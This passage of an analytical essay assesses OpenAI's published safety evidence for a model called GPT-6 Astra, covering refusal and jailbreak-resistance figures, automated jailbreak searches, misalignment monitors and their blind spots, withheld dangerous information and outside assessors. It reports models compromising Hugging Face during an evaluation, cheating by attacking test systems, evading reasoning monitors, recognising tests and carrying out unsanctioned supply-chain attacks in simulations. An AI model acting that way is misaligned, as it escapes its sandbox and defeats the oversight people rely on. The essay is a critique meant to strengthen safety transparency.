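| Harmful action by the model itself | Alignment training, a misalignment monitor, isolation | For alignment, elsewhere in the card |

The gap in the third row also weakens the biological argument. OpenAI is less concerned about a single bad answer because it thinks an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over several steps. This is plausible, but it means the pattern of behaviour across an account matters more than any one refusal. The summary omits what would be the most useful figure, the number of harmful requests a patient attacker could make before OpenAI restricted the account.

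The fourth row matters because trusted users face far fewer refusals. Under Daybreak Blue, the access programme for defenders, Astra completed 76.9% of requests for offensive security testing, compared with 7.4% under ordinary access. OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous requests, but for much of the rest it relies on its vetting of users, and it gives no figures for how often that vetting fails.

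### Evidence that the safeguards work

Most of the published figures concern refusals.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, severe biological prompts | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Safe responses, dual-use biological prompts | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign biological prompts not refused | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Attacks resisted, severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Attacks resisted, cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% |
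| SecureBio: requests it wanted refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

A score of 0.998 means that Astra responded unsafely to about one severe biological prompt in 500, compared with one in 18 for Sol. The improvement came with a small increase in refusals of benign prompts, from 1% to about 2%. The score covers the model without its monitors, so the complete system should do better.

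It is much harder to judge whether 0.998 is enough, because OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used or what proportion came from synthetic data, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards) and real use. The mix can greatly affect the score. Sol gave safe responses to 94.3% of the severe biological prompts in this test but resisted only 10.3% of the attacks in another test of severe biology. OpenAI built the second test from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so the result doesn't reflect ordinary use, though it is relevant to determined attackers.

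The precision of a score also depends on the size of the test set. OpenAI publishes 95% confidence intervals for the attack tests, and their width suggests that each test used roughly 400 prompts. It gives no interval for the 0.998 score. If that score reflected one failure in 500 prompts, the true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.1%.

The failure rate also affects how many attempts an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker needs ten unsafe answers and every prompt has the same independent chance of producing one. This would take about 175 prompts on average with Sol and about 5,000 with Astra, so OpenAI would have many more chances to notice an attacker using Astra. But real failures are not independent. Someone who finds a working jailbreak may be able to reuse it, in which case the average is a poor guide to that person's chances. OpenAI also does not estimate how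 many severe prompts it will receive. At 10,000 a week, a failure rate of one in 500 would mean 20 unsafe responses from the model every week, before the monitors caught any.

OpenAI also prints no efficacy threshold beside these scores, and readers can't infer one from the models it has released. Sol resisted 10.3% of the severe biological attacks, GPT-6 Luna 73.0% and Astra 98.2%, though the attacks were the same and all three models are High in biology. Even allowing for Sol's score being artificially low for the reason just given, OpenAI evidently accepts very different levels of resistance from the model itself, so its confidence must depend heavily on the other layers.

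OpenAI gives fewer figures for those layers. A fast classifier first checks whether the topic of each conversation is sensitive. A second model then examines anything the classifier flags and blocks high-risk answers. OpenAI reports the combined performance of the two in a table, and says in the text only that the second model performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. This is slightly worrying for a more capable model, because each answer the monitor misses could do more damage. OpenAI tested the monitors on deliberately difficult cases, including borderline conversations and ones its investigators wanted caught, so the error rates would not apply to normal traffic.

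SecureBio's result is a useful check because an outside organisation chose the requests. With safeguards, Astra gave a substantive answer to about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. This is compatible with the much lower figure of one in 500, because SecureBio may have included requests that OpenAI considers acceptable or only mildly risky. SecureBio had also noted when testing Sol that the answers a model gives instead of refusing vary a lot in risk. A breakdown by severity would settle much of this. Without one, the disagreement over which requests to refuse seems at least as important as how reliably Astra refuses the requests that OpenAI thinks it should.

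### Two hundred thousand GPU-hours

OpenAI also used AI systems to search for jailbreaks, especially universal ones, which work across many forbidden requests with little adjustment. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100 chips or their equivalent, which is almost 23 years on a single chip. The true total was larger, because the estimate leaves out the computing that the attacking systems used.

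OpenAI had reported over 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6. The Astra figure covers only part of the effort, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing, so the difference does not show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

Either way, the figure measures effort. In an appendix to the framework, OpenAI suggests a better measure for this kind of testing, "success per resources". For Astra, it published some of the resources used but not the number of successes. It says that old jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, but that searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against these. The 200,000 hours figure is reassuring if the search found two such jailbreaks, but not if it found 200. The testers could also see the model's reasoning and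 the internal safeguard policies, so an outsider would probably have needed more effort to find each jailbreak.

Four private firms also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI does not say how many hours the firms spent, so this could be strong or fairly weak evidence.

### Protection against the model itself

OpenAI relies first on alignment to keep Astra from doing harm on its own initiative. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. According to OpenAI, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. The tests are relevant because OpenAI designed them after its own models had compromised Hugging Face during a similar evaluation. But Astra often recognises that it is being tested, so its good behaviour there is less reassuring.

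The second layer is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI gives no detection rate for it in the safeguards summary, and in other tests Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning when told to. The published case for this danger therefore relies on the alignment tests more than is ideal.

### The risk that remains

The Astra summary contains no assessment of the remaining risk, whether as a number, a rating or a description. OpenAI writes instead that the internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards are sufficient for a public launch. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Path to Astra* that it wanted to "be transparent about what risks remain".

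The closest equivalent is a set of admissions spread through the card. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. It also accepts that the misalignment monitor may miss bad behaviour or catch it only after the harm has happened.

OpenAI can reasonably decline to publish a probability, because nobody has data on how often AI models contribute to mass-casualty attacks. An estimate of one in 10,000 a year could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But the assessment the framework calls for need not be a number. OpenAI could say whether it thinks the remaining risk is higher or lower than it was for GPT-5.6, or which of its three cyber catastrophes worries it most after safeguards. The framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks", so presumably someone has described those risks to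 them.

### The limits of the evidence

OpenAI does better on the last of the four items. It says that the refusal scores exclude the monitors and that the computing estimate is partial. It also describes specific gaps in coverage. The misalignment monitor does not run on one developer interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another, some requests have no lasting identifier, so the monitor can raise an alert but can't connect those requests or automatically pause the conversation.

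These disclosures are useful, and some are unflattering, but OpenAI doesn't say how much each one affected its conclusion. For example, it discloses that the monitor has a blind spot, but not how much of Astra's work falls within it.

### What changed with GPT-6.2

OpenAI moved the preparedness assessment close to the front of the GPT-6.2 card, published on 17 November 2026. The safeguards part now includes results on jailbreak resistance, which were in a separate chapter of the Astra card. It also covers distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of an OpenAI model.

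The new models were also less resistant to some jailbreaks. OpenAI says it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests in response. Mowshowitz was pleased that the company reported the problem plainly, but noted that the adjustment only partly fixed it. Readers need an efficacy threshold to judge a case like this, because a small loss of resistance may be harmless if the earlier model was far above the required level, but serious if it was only just above.

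### What standard did Astra have to meet?

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, objects that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" the risk would apply to any dangerous level of capability, so it defines almost nothing specific to High. For Critical, version 2's only rule was to halt development until OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, but continued Astra work that met its new security requirements. It restarted its large frontier training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that the rule requires it to specify a standard, not publish one, and that it let work continue only under stricter controls. But outsiders can't confirm that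 the standard was complete before the work resumed.

The requirements it has published are most specific about development inside the company. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI described several:

- Work that runs code written by a model needs stronger isolation, and a single breach must not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks.
- Monitoring has to cover every use of Astra with tools.
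- OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
- For the most serious alerts, staff who can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes should pause the activity.

In the card, OpenAI adds encryption of the stored model and alignment tests that can block a model from internal use. Someone with access could check whether OpenAI meets most of these requirements. The time limits are also meaningful, because Astra took 12 hours to break into a hardened operating system in OpenAI's trial, and a response within an hour or so could interrupt such an attack. A response that fast would help less against a model that misused access it already had, which might take minutes.

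The standard for the public release is much looser. *Path to Astra* says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. They must also "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. These aims are sensible, but OpenAI doesn't say how much effort a jailbreak should require, how many harmful actions a monitor may miss, or how quickly harmful actions must be detected and contained. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cyber attacks in OpenAI's test, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether 85% would have delayed the release.

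### Safety cases

OpenAI has since proposed something more demanding. Its September guidelines on safety cases say it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and doubted that its safety cases could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safety cases as part of OpenAI's process, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

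A published safety case would supply much of what the Astra summary lacks. It would have to begin with a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that an ordinary user could not get a working exploit for a hardened system without a stated amount of expert effort. OpenAI would then have to connect each safeguard to that claim and explain how the argument holds up if one safeguard fails. Readers could then see which step of the argument each test score supports.

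OpenAI does not appear to have published a safety case for Astra, GPT-6.2 or any other model. The guidelines also concern training, so a safety case that followed them might explain why OpenAI thought it was safe to continue a training run, but not why it thought the finished model was safe to sell.

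## What is withheld as dangerous information, and is the reason sound?

OpenAI leaves some information out of the Astra card because it considers it dangerous to publish, and in a few places it says so. It gives no reason for many other omissions, which only a reader who knows what a test report normally contains would notice.

### What OpenAI says it leaves out

In the preparedness section of the Astra card, OpenAI announces four omissions:

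- the details of the three biological scenarios it uses to test its safeguards
- parts of the internal Safeguards Report, such as information attackers could use
- the affected software in Sandbox Bench, one of its cybersecurity tests
- the product names, detailed configurations and exploit methods from the trials against a browser and an operating system

The notice about the scenarios is fairly informative. OpenAI outlines how they differ and says it showed them to selected third parties for feedback and validation. The notice about the Safeguards Report is a single sentence, which OpenAI repeats word for word in the appendices on GPT-6 Sol and Luna and on dots, its always-on agents. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI left out the assessment of remaining risk because it contained dangerous information or for some other reason.

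The GPT-6.2 card also omits the specific findings of the two pandemic experts who tried to draw dangerous ideas out of the model. According to the passage Turner quotes, publishing the findings could itself create a risk "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights".

### What is missing without comment

The text of the Astra card contains no sample questions from the biological tests and no transcripts of the model working on them. OpenAI prints excerpts of its models' reasoning elsewhere in the card, including one from a sabotage test that it labels "abridged and redacted" without explaining what it removed.

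OpenAI omits some statistical details, such as how many runs it averaged to get Astra's raw score on the virology test. The score was 55.78% of 322 questions, which comes to 179.6 questions, and the test gives no partial credit, so it must be an average of several runs. OpenAI also says little about how it prompted the model in most of the biological tests, beyond a general remark that it tried various methods "where relevant".

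These omissions probably have several different reasons, and most of the reasons should expire at some point.

| Likely reason | What is missing | Does OpenAI give this reason? | When it should expire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of misuse | Threat scenarios, parts of the Safeguards Report, findings on novel biological threats | Yes | Possibly never |
| Unpatched software | Product names, configurations, exploit methods | Yes | After the makers fix the flaws and users have had time to update |
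| Keeping answers out of training data | Questions from the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench | Only by implication, in noting that the material is unpublished | When OpenAI retires the test |
| Partners' unpublished data | Measurements behind the SHP2, coronavirus and phage tests | Only by implication | When the partners publish |
| Commercial secrecy | Possibly the 41 research bugs and the coding tasks for OpenAI's own hardware | No | When the information loses its commercial value |

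OpenAI can have more than one reason to withhold a test. If it retires the tacit-knowledge test, it will no longer need to keep the answers out of training data, but the questions would still be dangerous to publish because they are about making biological threats. Many of the TroubleshootingBench questions may be harmless, and OpenAI could release those.

If OpenAI's partners published their data, OpenAI would no longer need to keep it secret, but the test that uses it would be spoiled because later models might have seen the results in training. OpenAI therefore benefits if its partners publish late.

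The framework allows OpenAI to redact for commercial reasons, but OpenAI does not give this reason for any specific omission in the preparedness section. Readers have to guess whether an unexplained omission protects something valuable or whether nobody thought the detail worth including. The second explanation seems more likely for the omission of the number of runs.

### Has OpenAI released the software details?

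OpenAI wrote in the card that it had promptly reported the flaws from the browser and operating-system trials to the software's maintainers. Two days earlier, in *Path to Astra*, it had said it was also reporting the two previously unknown flaws from the newer version of ExploitBench.

The card's change log has six entries, which cover alignment tests, health scores and new appendices. None releases any of the withheld software details. This is not surprising, because the last entry is dated 29 September 2026, only 26 days after the card was published. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and for flaws reported by 3 September this period would have ended around 2 December.

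However, OpenAI did not commit to releasing the details. For Sandbox Bench, it is withholding them "while we work through the coordinated vulnerability disclosure process", which will eventually end. For the browser and the operating system, it cites "systems that may remain unpatched". Some owners never install updates, so this reason could justify withholding the details indefinitely.

The Critical determination depends on whether the targets were hardened. An outside security researcher could judge this much better if OpenAI later released the product's name, version and a list of the protections that were switched on. Publishing these details would take little work, because fixed flaws usually receive a number in a public catalogue, and OpenAI already cites two old V8 flaws by number elsewhere in the card.

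### The case for withholding

The most detailed argument for secrecy comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) discusses the information hazards and attention hazards of reporting biological tests. An attention hazard arises when a report makes people more aware of how AI could be misused, even if each fact in it was already available.

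The Forum's rule is precautionary. Developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create either hazard. It sorts information into three tiers:

- **Public:** the research question, the general methods, who took part, the main results and the limitations.
- **Trusted networks**, such as government agencies and selected researchers: complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of the results.
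- **Private:** specific ways to exploit a model, training data and private datasets.

OpenAI cites "FMF, 2025" when it withholds its three scenarios, but the card's reference list has no such entry. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists three briefs on AI and biology from that year, and the one on reporting tiers fits best. OpenAI's treatment of the scenarios is consistent with that brief, in which the Forum would share complete threat models only within trusted networks and keep those for the most severe threats mostly private.

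Withholding the scenarios seems right. A document that names a pathogen, an attacker and the steps where the attacker would need help is close to an attack plan. OpenAI also couldn't undo publication, but it could publish later if its caution turned out to be unnecessary.

A developer can report an alarming result without publishing the dangerous details. DNA-synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests whether models can help people evade this screening. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that a helpful-only version of the model produced the first response to receive full credit on both of SecureBio's criteria. It gives the model's overall score, 0.728, and mentions SecureBio's doubts about whether the response would work in practice. Because it doesn't describe the strategy, readers can see that the ability is growing, but the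 card gives an attacker almost no information about how to evade screening.

The argument for withholding is also fairly strong for some details of the safeguards, such as the number of harmful requests that leads OpenAI to restrict an account. An attacker who knew the exact limit could stay just below it. OpenAI could still publish a rough range from its own red-teaming, or report whether its simulated attackers were caught before they got enough help to matter.

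### What a checker needs

Much of the information an outside checker needs poses little danger, and the Forum puts a good deal of it in the public tier. It recommends that developers publish an example question with any hazardous details removed, the human experts' background, the human baseline, how they calculated the results, and any concerns about statistical power. It also thought they could publish general risk levels from before and after safeguards. OpenAI dropped its ratings of this kind four weeks after the Forum's brief came out.

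*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checks three model reports against a reporting checklist called STREAM, argues that fuller public reporting would also let a wider range of experts suggest better testing methods.

OpenAI already publishes such details for some tests. For its multiple-choice experiment on deliberate underperformance, it reported using 400 questions with three attempts at each, and gave 95% confidence intervals. These figures would not help an attacker. The text contains no equivalent information for the eight biological tests used to make the determination.

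The virology test shows why the missing details are useful. Leaving refused questions out of OpenAI's results gives Astra a score of about 60.2%. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra on its own virology test, also leaving out refusals, and got 57.8%. The small gap may come from the model version, the number of runs or the instructions, but readers can't tell which.

SecureBio disclosed more when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. It stated that its virology scores came from at least ten runs, gave the expert baseline and the dates it received access, and linked to a full report on its methods and limitations. Its published chart also compares OpenAI's models with competitors such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

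Prompting is a harder case. A detailed account of how OpenAI got the best performance out of a model could help someone misuse it. The Forum would share such methods only within trusted networks, though it acknowledges that many experts would publish them. As a compromise, it suggests publishing the hours spent or the general approach. OpenAI did roughly this in the cyber trials by stating the reasoning setting, the tools and the maximum number of assistants.

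The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability, partly so that outsiders can review the claim. Developers usually have less to hide in such cases, because a failed attempt gives an attacker little to copy. This applies to the finding that Astra is below Critical in biology. OpenAI could probably publish more about those four tests, including the answers to its survey of 14 experts, without adding much risk.

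### A biological test and a browser attack

OpenAI has good reason to keep the 60 questions in its tacit-knowledge test private. They focus on the points where people get stuck when making a biological threat, so the questions and answers could serve as a troubleshooting guide. Even publishing a separate score for each of the five stages might show an attacker where the model was most helpful. Those scores would also be too imprecise to help readers much, since each stage has only about 12 questions.

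But OpenAI could describe the procedure without revealing the questions. In the text on Astra, it does not say how many experts produced the 80% threshold, what their backgrounds were, or how many times the model answered each question. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI added on 22 September, labels the metric for this test "cons@32", which normally means the most common answer from 32 attempts. If OpenAI scored Astra in the same way, the result may overstate how well the model would do for someone who asks only once.

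GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2% on this test, half a question short of the threshold. OpenAI's table does not state whether this score is adjusted for refusals, which raised Astra's score by 16 questions. If it is, the usual 95% interval of about ten points either way is too wide to tell which side of the threshold Sol was on. If it isn't, the adjusted score could be well above the threshold. OpenAI could add a column showing whether each score is adjusted without revealing anything about the questions.

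OpenAI's omissions about the browser trial are also only partly justified. It clearly should withhold the exploit method while people still use vulnerable versions.

OpenAI's reason for withholding the product's name is weaker. Only a few browsers are in wide use, and attackers already study all of them. OpenAI also disclosed that the two flaws from ExploitBench were found in a test of V8, which suggests they were in Chrome. One could reply that the browser trial produced a complete attack, so naming the product might lead attackers to concentrate on it before a fix was ready. This would justify withholding the name for a few months, but not permanently.

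OpenAI has no security reason to leave out the number of targets and failed attempts. If it had added that the model failed against three other targets, without naming them, an attacker would have learned nothing useful.

### Are these limits particular to OpenAI?

The policy on threat scenarios extends beyond OpenAI. The Forum based its tiers on discussions with experts and described them as preliminary thinking across its member firms, which include several of OpenAI's main competitors. Judging by their titles, none of the 2026 briefs on the Forum's publications page revises the tiers or sets out equivalent ones for cybersecurity.

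The Forum's public tier also gives a rough standard for judging what OpenAI publishes about biology.

| What the Forum would make public | What the text of the Astra card contains |
|---|---|
| An example question, redacted if necessary | None for the eight current tests |
| The background of human participants | Given for three of the four High tests, but not for the tacit-knowledge test |
| The human baseline | Given for all four High tests |
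| How the results were calculated | The treatment of refusals, but not the number of runs |
| Concerns about statistical power | None for the biological tests |
| Other limitations | Several, including flaws in the two tests it was retiring |

OpenAI does a good job of reporting human baselines and the flaws it found in its own tests. The industry's shared caution about dangerous information can't explain the remaining gaps, because the Forum considered these details generally safe to publish. But the brief is only a recommendation, and other developers may not publish everything they agree is safe.

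### Between publishing and withholding

OpenAI could improve its summary of the Safeguards Report by listing each item it removed and the reason. An entry such as "assessment of remaining risk, withheld because it identifies the weakest safeguard" would reveal very little and would answer the question the current notice leaves open. OpenAI already lists informational assessments separately in the GPT-6.2 card and could do the same for withheld material.

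Another option is to withhold the findings but publish the conclusion, as OpenAI did with the two pandemic experts. This was reasonable for such sensitive work, but the conclusion was reassuring, and it isn't clear what OpenAI would have done with an alarming one. The Forum says that even a general finding may be too sensitive to publish if it confirms a specific new threat. If developers publish good news and withhold bad news, readers will get too favourable a picture, even if each decision is reasonable by itself.

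OpenAI could largely avoid this by promising, before such an exercise, to publish a one-sentence verdict whatever the result. An alarming verdict would attract some unwanted attention, but OpenAI accepted that in cybersecurity when it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

Sharing material with vetted outsiders can also help the public if readers learn what the outsiders thought of it. OpenAI does not name the third parties that saw its three biological scenarios or report their views. Without mentioning a pathogen, the third parties could have said whether the scenarios were realistic and covered the most important dangers.

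Delaying publication works well for problems that someone can fix. For weaknesses in AI models, the Forum suggests sharing details more widely after a repair or after a set period, such as 12 months. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example. With its biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio published the finding on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release, when the public could learn how serious the problem had been and attackers could no longer make much use of it.

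OpenAI could do the same for the software flaws. In the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each vulnerability report, which is a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if anyone changed the report. When OpenAI released the reports, readers could use the hashes to confirm that they were the ones it had when it rated Astra Critical.

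## Who sees more than the public, and what may they report?

Several groups see evidence that OpenAI leaves out of its system cards: its staff and board, testing firms under contract, a British government institute, four organisations that OpenAI brought inside the company in late 2026, and regulators. Their access helps the public only if they can look at the right evidence and report what they find.

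### Inside the company

OpenAI's employees may ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but the framework does not give them a right to publish it. An employee who thinks a determination is wrong can complain internally, and OpenAI has improved the process for doing so. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing rules, describes OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive among frontier developers.

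Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may also report concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The Act bars the company from retaliating against them for these reports, but it does not protect disclosures to the public.

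The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand any information about a release. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also presents material changes in that document to the committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which oversees systemic risk for European purposes. These bodies can see the whole argument for a release, but both are part of OpenAI, and neither framework requires them to publish their conclusions.

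### Testers under contract

OpenAI asks outside organisations such as SecureBio and Irregular to test its models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms in some detail. Testers apply their own methods to a risk area such as biosecurity. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results, and has let several read the models' reasoning. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

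Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, a tester may use its work for research or education only after submitting the text to OpenAI and getting written approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the review to those grounds. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased model, "including versions and snapshots thereof". A finding about an early checkpoint can therefore stay confidential after the finished model is released. In another excerpt, most information stops being confidential after two years, unless it is a trade secret.

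OpenAI has let outside testers publish some unflattering results. SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever refused requests in the DNA-screening test, and Irregular reported Astra's failures against fully hardened targets. If their contracts resemble the excerpts, OpenAI approved both publications. But readers would probably never hear of a report that OpenAI had blocked, because the contract terms are confidential.

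Limited time also constrains outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators across the industry often get days rather than weeks. More time lets them design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether models deceive their developers, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. OpenAI has sometimes given earlier access. It said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates.

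Charnock and colleagues also sort access by depth. Someone who can only send prompts and read the answers has "black-box" access, even if the model never refuses and its reasoning is visible. Deeper levels let an evaluator examine the model's internal activity or train it further. The paper suggests that black-box access may be enough for minor updates and low-risk models, and that the deepest level may suit models with large, sudden gains in capability. OpenAI's first Critical model would seem to qualify for that level. Most of the access OpenAI says it has given contracted testers is black-box.

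There is reason to be cautious about adding outside testers, though. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which recent models acted outside a test's intended boundaries. Cyber evaluations sometimes run with lowered safeguards, so every new testing site is another place where a dangerous model has to be contained.

Contracted testers mostly produce evidence about capabilities, which OpenAI then weighs. The closest thing to an outside review of a determination came in 2025 with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI tested whether a malicious user could train them further until they reached High in biology or cybersecurity. Repeating these experiments would have taken too much computing infrastructure, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results. Over several weeks, it gave them records of the tests and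 details of the training. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

That arrangement let readers see where the reviewers and the company differed. OpenAI said it hoped to extend the approach to other cases where outsiders couldn't run the tests themselves. The approach would have suited Astra's self-improvement determination, since OpenAI reported no outside evaluation for it and some of the tests used the company's own code and hardware.

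### The UK institute's hardest network

The UK AI Security Institute is a research organisation within the British government's technology department. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, is the best outside evidence so far for OpenAI's Critical cyber rating. It describes an attack on the hardest simulated company network that the institute has built. Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rates High, never did.

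The institute developed its harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. Unlike a typical hacking puzzle, the Zero Energy network had no attack route planted in it. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the network had gone through threat modelling and a security design review. The models had to find a weakness that its designers had tried to avoid.

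Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 75% on this network, but they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

The test had three important limits:

- The institute switched the models' cyber safeguards off.
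- Nobody was defending the network during the attack.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

Switching off the safeguards was the right way to test Astra's underlying ability, which is what the Critical determination is about, but the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model. The absence of defenders is a more serious limit, because a real security team might notice an intruder within five hours.

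The setup error is the most awkward of the three. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach Critical through a novel attack on a hardened target, but a model that starts with extra access has skipped part of the attack. How much this matters depends on how hard that part would have been, and a model that could work out the rest of the attack unaided might well have managed that part too.

Even so, the test provides direct evidence about whole attacks, while OpenAI's own evidence was mainly about the other route to Critical, finding unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The test adds little on that route because Zero Energy is only one network. On balance, the result seems to support the Critical rating for both models.

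The result came 89 days after Astra's release and two weeks after GPT-6.2's. In September, readers had outside evidence from Irregular's report, which was less favourable to OpenAI's conclusion.

The AI Security Institute also publishes results that are presumably unwelcome to OpenAI. On 28 September, it reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks target software that other programs depend on. Neither publication shows whether OpenAI could have blocked its release. The institute chose both tests and has no product to sell, which makes it more independent than a paid contractor. But it can hardly test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, without OpenAI's cooperation.

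### Four organisations inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar promise, and details of the attack on Hugging Face had emerged. On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors, each with their own subject, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

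| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What a model's internal workings reveal during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own analysis software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
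| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety case documents |

OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope, but the assessors have some freedom within it. METR, for example, sets its own priorities within the chosen training run, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce has published the fullest account of its conditions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

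The assessors keep control of their reports, but OpenAI sees them before publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the cuts affected its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights, except that it may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, which have no public system card.

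A statement about whether redactions affect a report's conclusions can be very useful to readers who can't see what was removed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. OpenAI's summary of the Astra Safeguards Report has no such statement from anyone outside the company.

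OpenAI may also ask assessors to delay publication. Its September principles for outside assessors had already included time to fix problems before findings become public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that someone could exploit, but harder to justify when it finds that a determination rested on poor evidence, since nobody could use that finding in an attack.

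Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence most likely to surprise it.

Transluce takes disputes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. If that doesn't resolve a dispute, Transluce can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so OpenAI's management can't keep them from the board.

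OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI also screens Transluce's staff for conflicts and must approve each person Transluce embeds. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

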